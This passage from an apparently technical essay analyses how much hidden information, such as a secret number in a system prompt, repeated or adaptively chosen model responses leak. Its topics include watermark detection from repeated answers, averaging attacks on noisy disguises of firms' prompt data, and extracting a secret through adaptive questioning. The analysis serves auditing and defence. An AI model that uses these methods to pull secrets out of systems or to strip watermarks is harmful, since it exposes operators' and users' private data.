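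The mutual information of 12.6 bits is an average over two outcomes. The observer has the entire password with probability 63% and nothing with probability 37%. After 100 responses, the average is only 1.9 bits, but the observer already has a 9.5% chance of holding the full password. A small average can therefore mean that every observer learns a little or that a few learn everything.

The example also shows how different the single-response leak and the long-run rate can be. Any two passwords share the uninformative responses, which have a total probability of 0.999. The Chernoff information of every pair is therefore −log2 0.999, or 0.0014 bits, so the shortfall halves every 693 responses. A single response leaks about two-thirds as much as in the running example, but total leakage approaches the ceiling 20 times more slowly.

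### A limit set by the number of responses

Counting frequencies also gives an upper limit that doesn't depend on the size of the secret. Suppose the observer repeats one query and each response is either yes or no. The order of the responses carries no information about X, so everything the observer learns is in K, the number of yeses. K can take only the n + 1 values from 0 to n, and its entropy can't exceed the logarithm of that number:

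I(X;Y1,…,Yn) ≤ H(K) ≤ log2 (n + 1)

A thousand responses can therefore reveal at most 9.97 bits, whether X is a four-digit number or a thousand-page document. An observer needs at least 9,999 responses to identify a random four-digit number with certainty this way, and more than a million to identify a 20-bit secret. The real requirement is higher because the count is noisy.

Unlike the sum bound, this count bound holds even if the responses are not conditionally independent given X, as when an unseen instruction in the prompt affects all of them. It is enough that they are independent and identically distributed given the whole internal state S, because then their order still carries no information.

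However, this limit applies only when the observer repeats the same query. If the observer sends several different yes-or-no queries, each has its own count, and their limits add up. Fourteen different queries, sent once each, have a combined limit of 14 bits, which is enough to identify the four-digit number.

For n repetitions of a response with k possible values, Boreale and colleagues give the exact number of possible frequency tables as n + k − 1 choose k − 1. The base-2 logarithm of this number is an upper limit on the total leakage in bits. With three possible responses and 1,000 repetitions, the limit is 18.9 bits.

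With free text, k becomes so large that the limit is useless. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different texts of 100 tokens, so the limit for a single response is 1,661 bits. A thousand such responses could in principle carry about 1.66 million bits. They will almost certainly all be different, so putting them in a frequency table discards only their order, which lowers the limit by about 8,500 bits.

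If an observer records only a yes or no for each text, such as whether it opens with a greeting, the count bound applies to that record. But the operator can't rely on the observer to ignore the rest of the text. To enforce the limit, the operator would have to restrict the output to two values, as in a service that only reports whether a message breaks a rule.

### Hidden variables with a continuous range

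If X can be any number in an interval, its entropy is infinite and total leakage has no ceiling. Wu and colleagues exclude this case from their theorem and note that leakage behaves fundamentally differently there.

Suppose X is the probability that a reply opens with a greeting, and the observer initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the observer estimates X from the share of n replies that open with a greeting, the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Quadrupling the number of replies therefore halves the error, which gives the observer one more bit of information about X. Total leakage thus grows like ½ log2 n, or like (d/2) log2 n if X consists of d separate numbers.

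Haussler and Opper trace this growth law for mutual information to early work by Ildar Ibragimov and Rafail Hasminskii. Clarke and Barron (1990) worked out the constant term in *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods*. They compare the true distribution of the n responses with the prediction of an observer who averages over all possible values of X. The relative entropy between the two is (d/2) log n + c, where c depends on the prior and on how sensitive the responses are to X. Averaging this relative entropy over X gives the mutual information.

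For the greeting rate, the formula gives a total of about 2.7 bits after 100 responses, 4.4 after 1,000 and 6.0 after 10,000. The count bound for 1,000 responses is 10 bits, more than twice the true total. The true total is lower because the number of greetings varies by roughly √n between sets of n responses, so nearby counts do not reliably indicate different greeting rates.

The factor of ½ depends on the response distribution changing smoothly with X. Haussler and Opper give a counterexample in which every observation is larger than X by a random amount, usually small. The smallest observation then locates X to within about 1/n, and total leakage grows like log n rather than ½ log n. If X is an entire unknown curve observed through noise, the total can grow in proportion to √n, because more data keeps revealing finer detail. Independence matters less, since Lattimore and Hutter (2014),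 in *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources*, obtain a result comparable to Clarke and Barron's for dependent observations whose distribution changes over time.

A computer stores every number with finite precision, so a ceiling always exists, but it can be too far away to matter. If software stored the greeting rate with 16 binary digits, an observer would need about a billion responses before the typical error of the estimate shrank to the size of the last digit. Until then, the logarithmic law would describe the leakage better.

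## Responses that reveal together what none reveals alone

The sum bound and the ceiling on total leakage both assume that the responses are conditionally independent given X. This is often false when X is a single fact inside a system prompt. Replies from separate conversations are independent given the whole internal state S, but X is only part of S, and the rest of S can keep the responses dependent even when X is known. The sum bound then holds for leakage about S but can fail for leakage about X.

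### Two fixed bits

Let X and Z be independent fair bits in a system prompt, both fixed. The observer wants to know X. For each response, the model tosses a fresh fair coin. On heads, it shows Z with the label "second". On tails, it shows X XOR Z with the label "first". (XOR, or "exclusive or", is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ.)

One response reveals exactly 0 bits about X, because each of the four possible responses has probability ¼ whether X is 0 or 1. A response labelled "second" shows Z, which is independent of X. A response labelled "first" shows whether X and Z are equal, which reveals nothing about X to someone who doesn't know Z.

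Two responses with different labels reveal X completely, because X XOR Z, combined with Z by another XOR, gives back X. Two responses with the same label show the same bit twice, and the observer still knows nothing about X. The labels differ half the time, so two responses reveal 0.5 bits on average. After n responses, the observer knows X unless all n labels are the same, which happens with probability 2 × (½)^n. Therefore

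I(X;Y1,…,Yn) = 1 − 2^(1−n)

Eight responses together reveal more than 0.99 bits about X, although each response alone reveals nothing about it. The table compares leakage about X with leakage about the whole state S, here the pair (X,Z). All columns after the first are in bits.

| Responses | Total about X | Added by the last response | Total about S | Added by the last response | Sum bound for S |
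|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 1.875 | 0.125 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.992 | 0.008 | 1.992 | 0.008 | 8 |

The information each response adds about X rises from 0 bits to 0.5 and then halves with each further response. The earlier proof of diminishing returns ruled out such a rise by assuming that old responses don't help someone who knows X predict new ones, but here they do. Someone who knows X faces 2 bits of uncertainty about the first response, one for the label and one for the bit shown. After reading it, that person can work out Z, so only the label of the second response is still uncertain, which is 1 bit. An observer who has read the first response but doesn't know X faces 1.5 bits of uncertainty about the second, so the second response adds 0.5 bits about X.

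The increments for S fall from the start. Each response alone narrows the four possible pairs (X,Z) to two, so it leaks 1 bit about S. A valid sum bound adds up these single-response leakages about S.

Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016), in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, prove the sum bound for outputs that are independent given a shared input, here S. They also show that the bound can fail without this condition, using a system that outputs a random bit and then the XOR of that bit with a secret bit. Each output alone leaks 0 bits, but the two together leak 1 bit.

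Krause and Guestrin use XOR to show that information gain need not have diminishing returns. Without them, their method for choosing queries in advance loses its guarantee. Suppose an observer can send two queries. One query shows Z, another shows X XOR Z, and a third gives the weak 60/40 clue about X from the running example. The method picks the weak query twice and obtains 0.057 bits, because each of the others adds no information about X on its own, even though those two together would have revealed X.

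Measuring the leakage of pairs of responses would be an unreliable safeguard, because larger sets can reveal information that no pair does. Suppose X is the XOR of ten fixed random bits, and each response shows one of them, chosen at random, and identifies which one it is. Any nine responses leave at least one bit unseen, so they reveal nothing about X. An auditor who tested every combination of up to nine responses would find no leak. After 27 responses, an observer has about an even chance of having seen all ten bits and so being able to compute X. After 50, the chance is 95%.

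Ordinary records can unintentionally have a similar structure. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) describes a system of language-model agents that each hold a different table of harmless data, such as one that links customer IDs to names and one that links IDs to purchases. Someone who learns only that User123 bought a blood pressure monitor learns little about any named person. If a second answer gives the customer's name, the purchase becomes a clue about that person's health, with the ID playing the role of Z.

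### A watermark that shows only in repeated answers

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a provider puts into a model's text so it can recognise the text later. Let X be whether the provider uses a watermark, and Z the secret key that determines the pattern. A "distortion-free" watermark replaces the random choice of each token with a choice computed from the key and the preceding tokens. Averaged over all possible keys, a response has exactly the same distribution as it would without the watermark. Someone who doesn't know the key therefore learns 0 bits about X from one response.

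But the key stays the same, so the same preceding tokens lead to related choices of next token, and in some schemes to the same choice. *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls a watermark weakly distortion-free if it preserves the distribution of one response, and strongly distortion-free if it preserves the joint distribution of any number of responses. It shows that the existing schemes are only weakly distortion-free.

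*SOLO* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested the default watermark in vLLM, a program for running language models, by having Qwen2.5-7B answer each of 600 trivia questions ten times. All ten short answers were identical for 99.9% of the questions with the watermark, compared with 36% without it. If an observer knows these two rates and initially considers a watermark as likely as not, checking whether ten answers to one question are identical provides about 0.43 bits of information about X. A question that the unwatermarked model answers in many different ways would provide more.

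Someone who has the key may need only one response to detect the watermark. On mathematics problems answered in a structured format, a detector with the key identified 51.6% of individual watermarked responses at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark*, prove that no detectable watermark can preserve the model's distribution when someone repeats the same prompt under a fixed key. If the responses are independent given the key, the key is a hidden variable, and the result follows from the earlier argument that repeated samples overlap whenever the hidden variable affects them.

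Guo and colleagues avoid this result when a user requests several responses at once. Their software records which contexts it has already used with the key and switches to true randomness when one recurs. The responses to that request then have exactly the same joint distribution as unwatermarked responses. However, the software starts a new record for each request, so an observer who sends the same request again can still look for repetition.

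### Bounding the whole state

The sum bound can be repaired by applying it to S. Since X is a function of S, the chain rule gives

I(S;Y1,…,Yn) = I(X;Y1,…,Yn) + I(S;Y1,…,Yn|X)

The last term is what the responses reveal about the rest of S to someone who knows X. It can't be negative, so the responses reveal at least as much about S as about X. They are also independent given S, so the sum bound applies to S. Together these facts give

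I(X;Y1,…,Yn) ≤ I(S;Y1,…,Yn) ≤ Σ I(S;Yi)

This holds no matter how X is related to the rest of the state, as long as the observer fixes the queries in advance. But S must include every fixed factor that the responses share. If an auditor leaves out a watermark key or a reused random seed, the second inequality can fail.

This bound can be very loose. In the two-bit example, it reaches 1 bit after one response, when the true leakage about X is still zero. A long system prompt makes the problem worse. If each reply reveals 5 bits about the whole prompt, such as its language, its tone and the products it mentions, the bound after three replies is 15 bits, more than the 13.3 bits of uncertainty in a random four-digit number. To guarantee that a thousand replies leak at most 1 bit about the number, the operator would have to show that each reply reveals at most 0.001 bits about the whole prompt.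 Such a prompt would have too little visible effect on the replies to be of much use.

A cheaper bound is available if X is independent of the rest of S, which we can call R. This would be true of a number that the operator picked at random after writing everything else. The bound is

I(X;Y1,…,Yn) ≤ I(X;Y1,…,Yn|R) ≤ Σ I(X;Yi|R)

The first inequality holds because R is independent of X, so a reader who knows R learns at least as much about X from the responses, on average, as a reader who doesn't. The second is the sum bound for a reader who knows R. Both steps appear in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* (Cuff and Yu, 2016), a study of a standard for releasing statistics about a database without exposing any one person's entry.

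Each term in the new sum is the leakage about X to someone who already knows everything else in the state, so a response that reveals only the prompt's tone adds nothing to the sum. An auditor can estimate the leakage for a given prompt by changing only the digits and comparing the responses. In the two-bit example, someone who knows Z learns X from every response labelled "first", so the new sum grows by 0.5 bits per response instead of 1.

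Without independence, the bound conditioned on R can fail completely. Cuff and Yu give the example of a large database in which every entry is the same unknown bit. Publishing the average with a little noise reveals that bit to the public, but reveals nothing new about one entry to someone who knows the others. A system prompt that states the number twice has the same problem. If X is the first copy, then R contains the second, so a reader who knows R has nothing left to learn about X, and the bound is zero even if the model prints the number in every reply.

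### The missing lighthouse

Holtzman and West found a natural example of a clue that an observer can interpret only after learning something else. In one version of their story-writing test, they told models to avoid any theme or image associated with the secret word. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote one story for each of 15 words and set 10 or 11 of the stories in a lighthouse, including those for "violin", "copper" and "entropy". When the secret word was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room.

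Someone who reads only the hospital story has no particular reason to think of lighthouses. A reader needs several of the other stories to learn the model's habit and notice the exception. Here the habit, which is in the model's weights, plays the role of Z. If the words behind different stories are chosen independently, a story written for "violin" reveals nothing by itself about the word behind the hospital story, but it makes the hospital story more informative by helping to show what the model usually writes.

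Holtzman and West suggest that an observer could identify the word by elimination, but one story is not enough. Three or four of the stories for other words also lacked a lighthouse, so its absence only narrows the possibilities to four or five words.

More stories written under the same word could show whether that word is "lighthouse". Suppose that, for each of the other 14 words, every story independently has a three-quarters chance of being set in a lighthouse. An observer knows this and starts with all 15 words equally likely. If five stories from one prompt contain no lighthouse, the probability that the word is "lighthouse" rises from 7% to about 99%. The three-quarters rate is a guess based on one story per word, and the true rate may differ between words.

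### When more samples never help

If every response in the two-bit example instead showed only X XOR Z, the first response would reveal whether X and Z are equal, and every later response would repeat it. Even after a million responses, X would still be equally likely to be 0 or 1.

Statisticians call X nonidentifiable in this situation. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains that once the quantity the data can determine is known, here X XOR Z, the data provide no further information about a nonidentifiable one. An observer can still learn something about X indirectly. If Z is 0 with probability 0.9, for example, then X XOR Z equals X with probability 0.9, and the first response reveals 1 − h(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits about X. Further responses add nothing while Z stays fixed, but evidence would accumulate if a biased Z were redrawn for each response.

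An unknown habit of the model can hide a secret in a similar way. Suppose a model's sample invoices never contain the digit 7. The model may be avoiding 7s because the protected number contains one, or it may avoid them whatever the prompt says. If the invoices would look the same in both cases, a thousand more from that prompt won't show which is true. An observer who can use the same model with a different prompt can check for the habit directly.

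Whether a mask will hold depends on whether some change in the rest of S can exactly cancel the effect of a change in X. Measuring how much a single response leaks about X doesn't show this, because the leakage is zero in both versions of the two-bit example when Z is a fair bit. Changing X while holding Z fixed doesn't show it either, because the responses change in both versions.

In the version that always shows X XOR Z, flipping Z cancels the effect of flipping X, so the states (0,0) and (1,1) produce identical responses. In the original version, all four states have different response distributions. Doob's theorem (*A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, 2018) therefore guarantees that an observer's beliefs converge on the true state, and so on the true value of X, as responses accumulate. The only possible exceptions are a set of states with zero prior probability.

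For cases in between, group together all states that give the same response distribution for every query the observer can send, and let C be the group that contains the true state. With enough responses to each query, total leakage about X approaches

I(X;C) = H(X) − H(X|C)

This ceiling is 1 bit in the original example. In the masked version, it is 0 bits if Z is a fair bit and 0.53 bits if Z is 0 with probability 0.9. The groups must consist of whole states. Grouping the values of X by their single-response distributions, as in the earlier calculation, would put 0 and 1 together in the original example and wrongly give a ceiling of 0 bits.

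An operator who relies on a mask therefore has to check every query the observer can send, including queries to the same model under other prompts. Even a rare failure can remove the protection. If each response had a one in a thousand chance of showing Z and otherwise showed X XOR Z, a thousand responses would reveal X with probability of about 63%.

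## Fresh and reused randomness

In the masked version of the two-bit example, a million responses reveal no more than one does, because the mask Z stays fixed. Anyone who adds noise to protect a hidden value can either draw the noise once and reuse it, as here, or draw new noise for every release. Fresh noise is usually worse against a persistent observer, although it looks safer because no two releases share a secret.

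### Noise that averages out

Survey researchers have used random noise to protect individual answers since the 1960s. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes a version that uses two coins. A person asked a sensitive yes-or-no question secretly tosses the first coin and tells the truth if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they toss the second coin and answer yes or no according to the result. The answer is true 75% of the time, so a single "yes" doesn't prove that the person's true answer is yes. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, one answer leaks 1 − h(0.25), or about 0.19 bits.

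The protection disappears if the researcher keeps asking the same question and the person tosses new coins each time. Each "yes" multiplies the odds of a true yes by 3, and each "no" divides them by 3. After 75 yeses and 25 noes, the odds are 3^50 to 1, and Erlingsson and colleagues put the chance that the truth is "no" at about 1.4 × 10^−24.

Noise added to numbers fails in the same way, because the error in the average of n independent noisy copies shrinks as 1/√n. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (2019) used averaging to recover true values from a synthetic dataset protected by the noise algorithm of TableBuilder, the Australian statistics bureau's online tool.

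Suppose instead that the person tosses the coins once, writes down the answer and repeats it whenever asked. The first answer leaks 0.19 bits, and repeating it leaks nothing more. In the running example, one stored toss of the 60/40 coin leaks 0.029 bits however often the model repeats it, while 100 fresh tosses leak 0.92 bits.

### The cap on reused noise

Let V be a noisy copy of X, drawn once. Suppose the system computes every release from V, perhaps with extra randomness that is unrelated to X. Someone who knows V then learns nothing more about X from the releases, so I(X;Y1,…,Yn|V) = 0. The chain rule can take V and the releases in either order:

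I(X;V) + I(X;Y1,…,Yn|V) = I(X;Y1,…,Yn) + I(X;V|Y1,…,Yn)

The second term is zero and the last can't be negative. Therefore

I(X;Y1,…,Yn) ≤ I(X;V)

This is the data-processing inequality, which also limits what any reader can work out from a response. Together, the n releases can reveal no more about the hidden variable than the noisy copy does, however large n is.

Google's Chrome browser has used the method of Erlingsson and colleagues to collect statistics about its users' settings. Chrome adds fresh noise to the stored noisy answer for each report, because an answer that never changed could be used to track the user. In their example, a stored bit matches the true bit with probability 0.75, and a report then shows a 1 with probability 0.75 if the stored bit is 1 and 0.5 if it is 0. If the true bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, one report leaks 0.012 bits. Over repeated reports, the fresh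 noise averages out and the total leak grows, but it levels off at 0.19 bits because an observer who has worked out the stored bit still can't be certain of the true one.

The cap applies to a value that stays the same. A browser that reported its user's age in days would need a new stored answer every day, and since the ages are related, the noise would average out again. *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin, 2017) addresses this problem for daily app usage, which changes by a few seconds even when a person's habits stay the same. Its method, which Microsoft deployed on millions of Windows devices, rounds the usage time first, so that small changes usually don't alter the stored response. When the stored response does change, it reveals that the underlying value has changed, but not the old or new value. The method also adds some fresh noise to hide when these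 changes happen.

### A firm's numbers in its prompts

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets*, compared fresh and reused randomness in prompts to language models. The hidden numbers belong to the user, and the observer is the model provider. For example, a bakery that asks a cloud model how to price a wholesale order has to give its price and unit cost. The bakery's software can disguise these numbers before sending the prompt and restore them in the answer, but the provider sees every prompt from the account, and many concern the same numbers.

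Real firms keep their costs secret, so there would be no way to score an attack on them. Li and colleagues therefore generated 300 synthetic firms in six sectors, with typical profit margins taken mostly from US tax statistics. They tested four disguises:

- Shared scaling multiplies every amount of money in a prompt by one random key between 0.1 and 10.
- Per-field scaling draws a separate key for each amount.
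- Order-preserving substitution passes the numbers through a random increasing function, or map, so larger numbers stay larger.
- *Prεεmpt* (2025), a published system for cleaning prompts, adds random noise to each amount.

Their Bayesian attacker knows how each disguise works but not the keys, maps or noise. It starts from a table of typical prices, costs and margins for each kind of product, weighs possible prices and costs by how well they explain the numbers in the prompts, and reports the middle of the resulting distribution. An estimated margin (the share of the price left after the unit cost) counts as a hit if it is within 5 percentage points of the true margin, and an estimated unit cost counts if it is within 10% of the true cost.

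Shared scaling gave away every margin in a single prompt, because the common key cancels when cost is divided by price. The other three seemed to protect margins. An attacker who ignored the prompt and guessed from the table hit 28.1% of them, and reading one disguised prompt changed that by between −0.6 and +4.4 points. (*Prεεmpt* did leak unit costs at this stage, by 10 to 22 points.)

Sixty of the firms then each asked 16 questions about an unchanged product, with a new key, map or noise draw for every question. For these products, guessing from the table alone gave the correct margin 20.0% of the time and the correct unit cost 15.0% of the time.

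| Disguise, with fresh randomness | Target | Hits after 1 query | Hits after 16 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scaling | Unit cost | 27.8% | 68.9% |
| Per-field scaling | Unit cost | 18.9% | 57.2% |
| Per-field scaling | Margin | 17.8% | 33.9% |
| Order-preserving substitution | Margin | 25.0% | 59.4% |
| Order-preserving substitution | Unit cost | 20.6% | 26.7% |
| *Prεεmpt*, weakest noise tested | Margin | 18.9% | 51.1% |

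The 95% intervals on these gains are wide, roughly 10 points either side, but only the interval for the unit-cost gain under order-preserving substitution includes zero. With the strongest noise tested, the margin gain for *Prεεmpt* was just 8.3 points, and in a second set of generated firms it was no longer clearly above zero.

The attacker that reached 59.4% looks at one price and its cost. If the firm reused its map, this attacker would see the same two numbers 16 times, so reuse would look safe even if it weren't. For a fair comparison, Li and colleagues built another attacker that considers all the products shown under a map together, and ran it on both arrangements. Its margin hits rose from 23.9% to 53.9% with fresh maps, but only to 24.4% with one reused map. The gain was 29.4 points larger with fresh maps (95% interval 18.3 to 40.6), and 25.6 points larger in the second set of firms.

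### Why fresh keys give the numbers away

Suppose a price is $100 under shared scaling and the first key is 0.5, so the provider sees $50. Since keys lie between 0.1 and 10, the true price must be between $5 and $500. If the next key is 3, the provider sees $300, which puts the price between $30 and $3,000. Together, the two prompts narrow the range to between $30 and $500. In general, the price is at least a tenth of the largest number shown and at most ten times the smallest.

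Li and colleagues prove how fast this range shrinks when the logarithm of the key is uniform between log a and log b. After n exact observations, the possible values of the logarithm of the price form an interval with expected width

2 log(b/a) / (n + 1)

With natural logarithms and keys from 0.1 to 10, the width is 4.61 after one query, a hundredfold range of prices. After 16 queries it is 0.54, a range of about 1.7-fold. The width shrinks like 1/n, faster than the 1/√n of ordinary averaging, because the key has sharp limits and a key near either limit rules out many prices at once.

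A different distribution of keys would change how fast the information leaks but wouldn't stop the leak. On a logarithmic scale, scaling adds a random amount to the true value, so a higher price shifts the distribution of numbers that the provider sees. No probability distribution on a line stays the same when it is shifted. Each price therefore gives a different distribution, and a second theorem in the paper shows that an ideal observer's beliefs converge on the true values.

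Shifting a uniform distribution on a circle leaves it unchanged. Suppose a system adds a random four-digit key to the hidden number 4071 and keeps only the last four digits of the sum. If all 10,000 keys are equally likely, so are all 10,000 results, whatever the hidden number is. If the system draws a new key for each release, the results leak nothing about the hidden number, no matter how many are released. But they can't be used as prices, because they don't preserve the ratios, differences or order of the original numbers.

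A disguise can also leak one feature of the numbers and nothing else. If software replaced a firm's numbers with random numbers in the same order, drawn without regard to the original sizes, the provider would learn the ranking from the first prompt and nothing more from later ones. The order-preserving disguise in the experiment leaked more because it divides a fixed public scale into intervals and maps each interval at random. A number's disguised value then depends on its position on that scale as well as its rank, so each fresh map gives the provider another noisy reading of that position. More regular maps leaked more. Across the maps tested, the gain in margin hits over 16 queries ranged from 12.2 to 51.1 points.

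That disguise is the researchers' own version of a design by Zhang and colleagues, whose code they could not find. It fills in details that the original description doesn't specify and omits a step that rewrites the topic of the prompt, so the 59.4% figure doesn't show how much the original leaks. The synthetic firms are another limitation because their prices and the spread of those prices are assumed. Most of the gains remained when the attacker's table came from a different model of the population, and when prices and costs drifted by up to 5% between queries. A better attacker might recover more, whether the randomness is fresh or reused.

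### Can the observer learn a reused key?

A reused key is a fixed hidden variable, so an observer can collect evidence about it, and the cap doesn't rule this out. In Li and colleagues' theorem on reuse, V is the full-precision disguised version of every number the firm shows in any prompt, and the firm must decide in advance which numbers to show. If later prompts include more products, V contains more than the first prompt did. Under shared scaling, the typical prices of those extra products help an observer narrow down the key, and anyone who has the key can recover all the original numbers.

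In the experiment this effect was small, if it existed. With one reused scaling key, unit-cost hits rose by 8.9 points over 16 queries (interval −2.2 to 20.6), compared with 41.1 points for fresh keys. For the order-preserving disguise, another attacker tracked thousands of candidate maps and allowed for rounding in the displayed numbers. It gained 5.6 points in margin hits under a reused map (interval −3.3 to 14.4), and nothing in the second set of firms. These results are compatible with no learning, but they don't rule out a gain of 14 points.

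The test was also mild, because each prompt showed at most three products and the attacker knew only what such products typically cost. A real bakery may list its prices on its website. Under shared scaling, dividing one disguised price by the true price gives the key, and if the firm reuses that key, the provider can work out every unit cost in every prompt. With fresh keys, a known price reveals the key only for prompts that contain that price. A reused key may therefore be no better than fresh keys for a firm whose numbers are partly public.

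### Stored answers and new questions

For *Prεεmpt*, Li and colleagues suggest storing one noisy version of each number, but they did not test it. Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents*, tested this kind of storage with medical data. In their set-up an agent holds a patient's measurements, and an outside service that is supposed to make a diagnosis keeps asking for the same one. With fresh noise, the service's error in estimating the measurement fell from 16.5% after one such request to 5.9% after 16. With a stored noisy value it stayed at 22.4%. (The fresh figure is lower from the start because the diagnosis itself requires one more release.)

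New questions don't help this service either. If it asks for the patient's body mass index, the agent computes it from the stored noisy height and weight, so the answer is one more function of V. An agent that computed the index from the true measurements and then added separate noise would give the service new information about both measurements. The paper's theorem is too weak to show that new questions don't help, because its upper bound on an attacker's advantage is a sum of terms that are each at least 1, and the advantage can never exceed 1 anyway. But the argument behind the theorem needs only the data-processing inequality, which shows that the service gains nothing from further requests.

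A language model can repeat itself without any stored noise. Under greedy decoding it always picks the most likely next token, and *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) notes that the same prompt, model and output length then always give the same output. Repeating the query reveals nothing new, but the first answer may reveal more than a randomly sampled one would. In the running example, the more likely bit is 1 when X is 1 and 0 when X is 0, so a greedy model would reveal X in one response. If the probabilities of a 1 were 0.7 and 0.6 instead, a greedy model would answer 1 in both cases and leak nothing about X, whereas repeated random sampling would eventually reveal it.

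The second case occurs with memorised training text. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) gives an example in which greedy decoding misses a passage because one of its tokens is only the second most likely at that point. Random sampling has a 16.2% chance of producing the passage on each attempt, and an 83% chance of producing it at least once in ten attempts.

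Even with greedy decoding, a real server doesn't always give the same answer to the same prompt. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server processes several users' requests in one batch, whose size can slightly change the results of the arithmetic. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studies a similar effect from reusing stored computations for the start of a prompt. When two tokens are almost equally likely, these small differences can change the answer, so a persistent observer may still get some fresh randomness from a greedy model.

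Providers can also make random sampling repeatable by fixing its seed, the number that determines the random choices. *CoRun* (2026) ran 32 prompts on each of three models with a fixed seed, first alone and then in a batch of 32, and got identical tokens, though only for outputs of up to eight tokens. If the seed is secret and never changes, repeated queries in the running example leak 0.029 bits in total. But the software described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) lets users set the seed for each request, so an observer can get fresh randomness by changing it each time.

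Knowing the seed can also make each response more informative. Suppose the seed yields a random number between 0 and 1, and the response is 1 if that number is below a threshold, which is 0.6 when X is 1 and 0.4 when X is 0. An observer who can compute the number from the seed, perhaps with a copy of the model, learns X from the response if the number is between 0.4 and 0.6, and learns nothing otherwise. This observer gets 0.2 bits per response on average, about seven times as much as one who can't compute the number.

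Reusing the same noise whenever a query is repeated protects only against exact repeats. Diffix, a commercial system for querying private databases, adds "sticky" noise that depends on how the query's conditions are worded and which people match them. Identical queries get identical noise, so its makers allowed unlimited queries. In *When the Signal is in the Noise*, Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018) got around this by adding conditions that changed a query's wording but not its meaning, which produced new noise each time. They also compared pairs of queries that match the same people unless the target has the private attribute. If the two groups are the same, much of the noise cancels, so the remaining noise helps to reveal the attribute. On four real datasets, they inferred private attributes for at least 93% of people, with accuracy between 93.3% and 97.1%, using a median of 304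 queries per person.

Diffix adds noise to each answer but computes the answer from the true data, so the total leakage is not limited to what one noisy copy of the data would reveal. The same applies to a language model that stores its replies. If a user rewords a request for an invoice, the model writes a new reply with the true number in its prompt. *Reconstruction Limits for Repeated Differentially Private Aggregates* (2026) similarly distinguishes repeated queries from new ones for noisy statistics. Repeating a query only improves the estimate of one combination of the hidden values, while a new query can expose another combination.

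To get the cap, an operator would have to put a noisy copy of the secret in the system prompt instead of the secret itself. That can work for a sales figure or a patient's weight, but not for a password that the model has to check exactly.

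## Observers who choose each question after seeing the last answer

The sum bound assumes that the observer fixes the queries in advance. Someone trying to get a secret out of a chatbot will probably use each reply to choose the next prompt, which is called adaptive questioning. An adaptive observer can learn far more than the sum of the single-response leaks, even if X is the whole internal state and every response uses fresh randomness.

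### A code and a text

Suppose a system holds a random 10-bit code A and a random 100-bit text B, and nothing else. X is the pair (A,B), so there are 110 bits to learn. The observer can send two kinds of query:

- A bit query asks for one chosen bit of A, and the system returns it.
- A code query names a 10-bit code. The system returns B if the code equals A, and otherwise 100 fresh random bits.

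A rough counterpart is a customer-service model that reads out an account record to anyone who gives the right PIN, although the model would normally indicate when a PIN is wrong.

Before any response arrives, a bit query leaks exactly 1 bit. The response to a code query is equally likely to be any string of 100 bits, so its entropy is 100 bits. Someone who knows X can predict it completely if the named code is A, which has probability 1/1024, and otherwise not at all. The leak is therefore

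I(X;Y) = 100 − (1023/1024) × 100 = 100/1024 ≈ 0.098 bits

An auditor who measured every possible query in this way would correctly find that none leaks more than 1 bit.

If the observer fixes eleven queries in advance, the responses are independent given X, and the sum bound limits the total to 11 bits. The best fixed list has one query for each of the ten bits of A and one query with a guessed code. All eleven together reveal 10.1 bits on average.

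An adaptive observer also starts with ten bit queries, but reads the responses and then names the code they form in an eleventh query, to which the system returns B. The eleven queries reveal all 110 bits, ten times as many as the sum bound would allow.

The last query is the kind that leaked 0.098 bits at the start. Once the observer knows k bits of A, 2^(10−k) codes remain possible, and a query that names one of them leaks 100/2^(10−k) bits.

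| Bits of A already known | Codes still possible | Leak of a code query, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 0.098 |
| 4 | 64 | 1.56 |
| 7 | 8 | 12.5 |
| 9 | 2 | 50 |
| 10 | 1 | 100 |

Each bit of the code is only one bit of information, but learning it doubles what a well-chosen code query leaks.

### The step that fails

The chain rule still holds. Let L(q,p) be the leak of query q when the observer's probabilities for X are p. Then the total leakage is the average, over all the ways the exchange could go, of

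L(q1,p0) + L(q2,p1) + … + L(qn,pn−1)

Here p0 is the initial distribution and pi is the observer's distribution after i responses. The observer picks each query using the responses so far. In the example, the sum has ten terms of 1 bit and one of 100 bits. The error is to replace p10 with p0 in the last term, which counts it as 0.098 bits instead of 100.

With fixed queries the same replacement is safe, even though the observer's beliefs change just as much. Suppose the eleventh query names the code 0110100111 whatever the first ten responses were. That code is right in one case out of 1,024, where the query leaks 100 bits. It leaks nothing in the other cases, so the average is still 0.098 bits. Conditional independence guarantees that earlier responses never increase a fixed query's average leakage, though they can increase it greatly in particular cases. The adaptive observer names the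 right code every time, so its eleventh query always leaks 100 bits.

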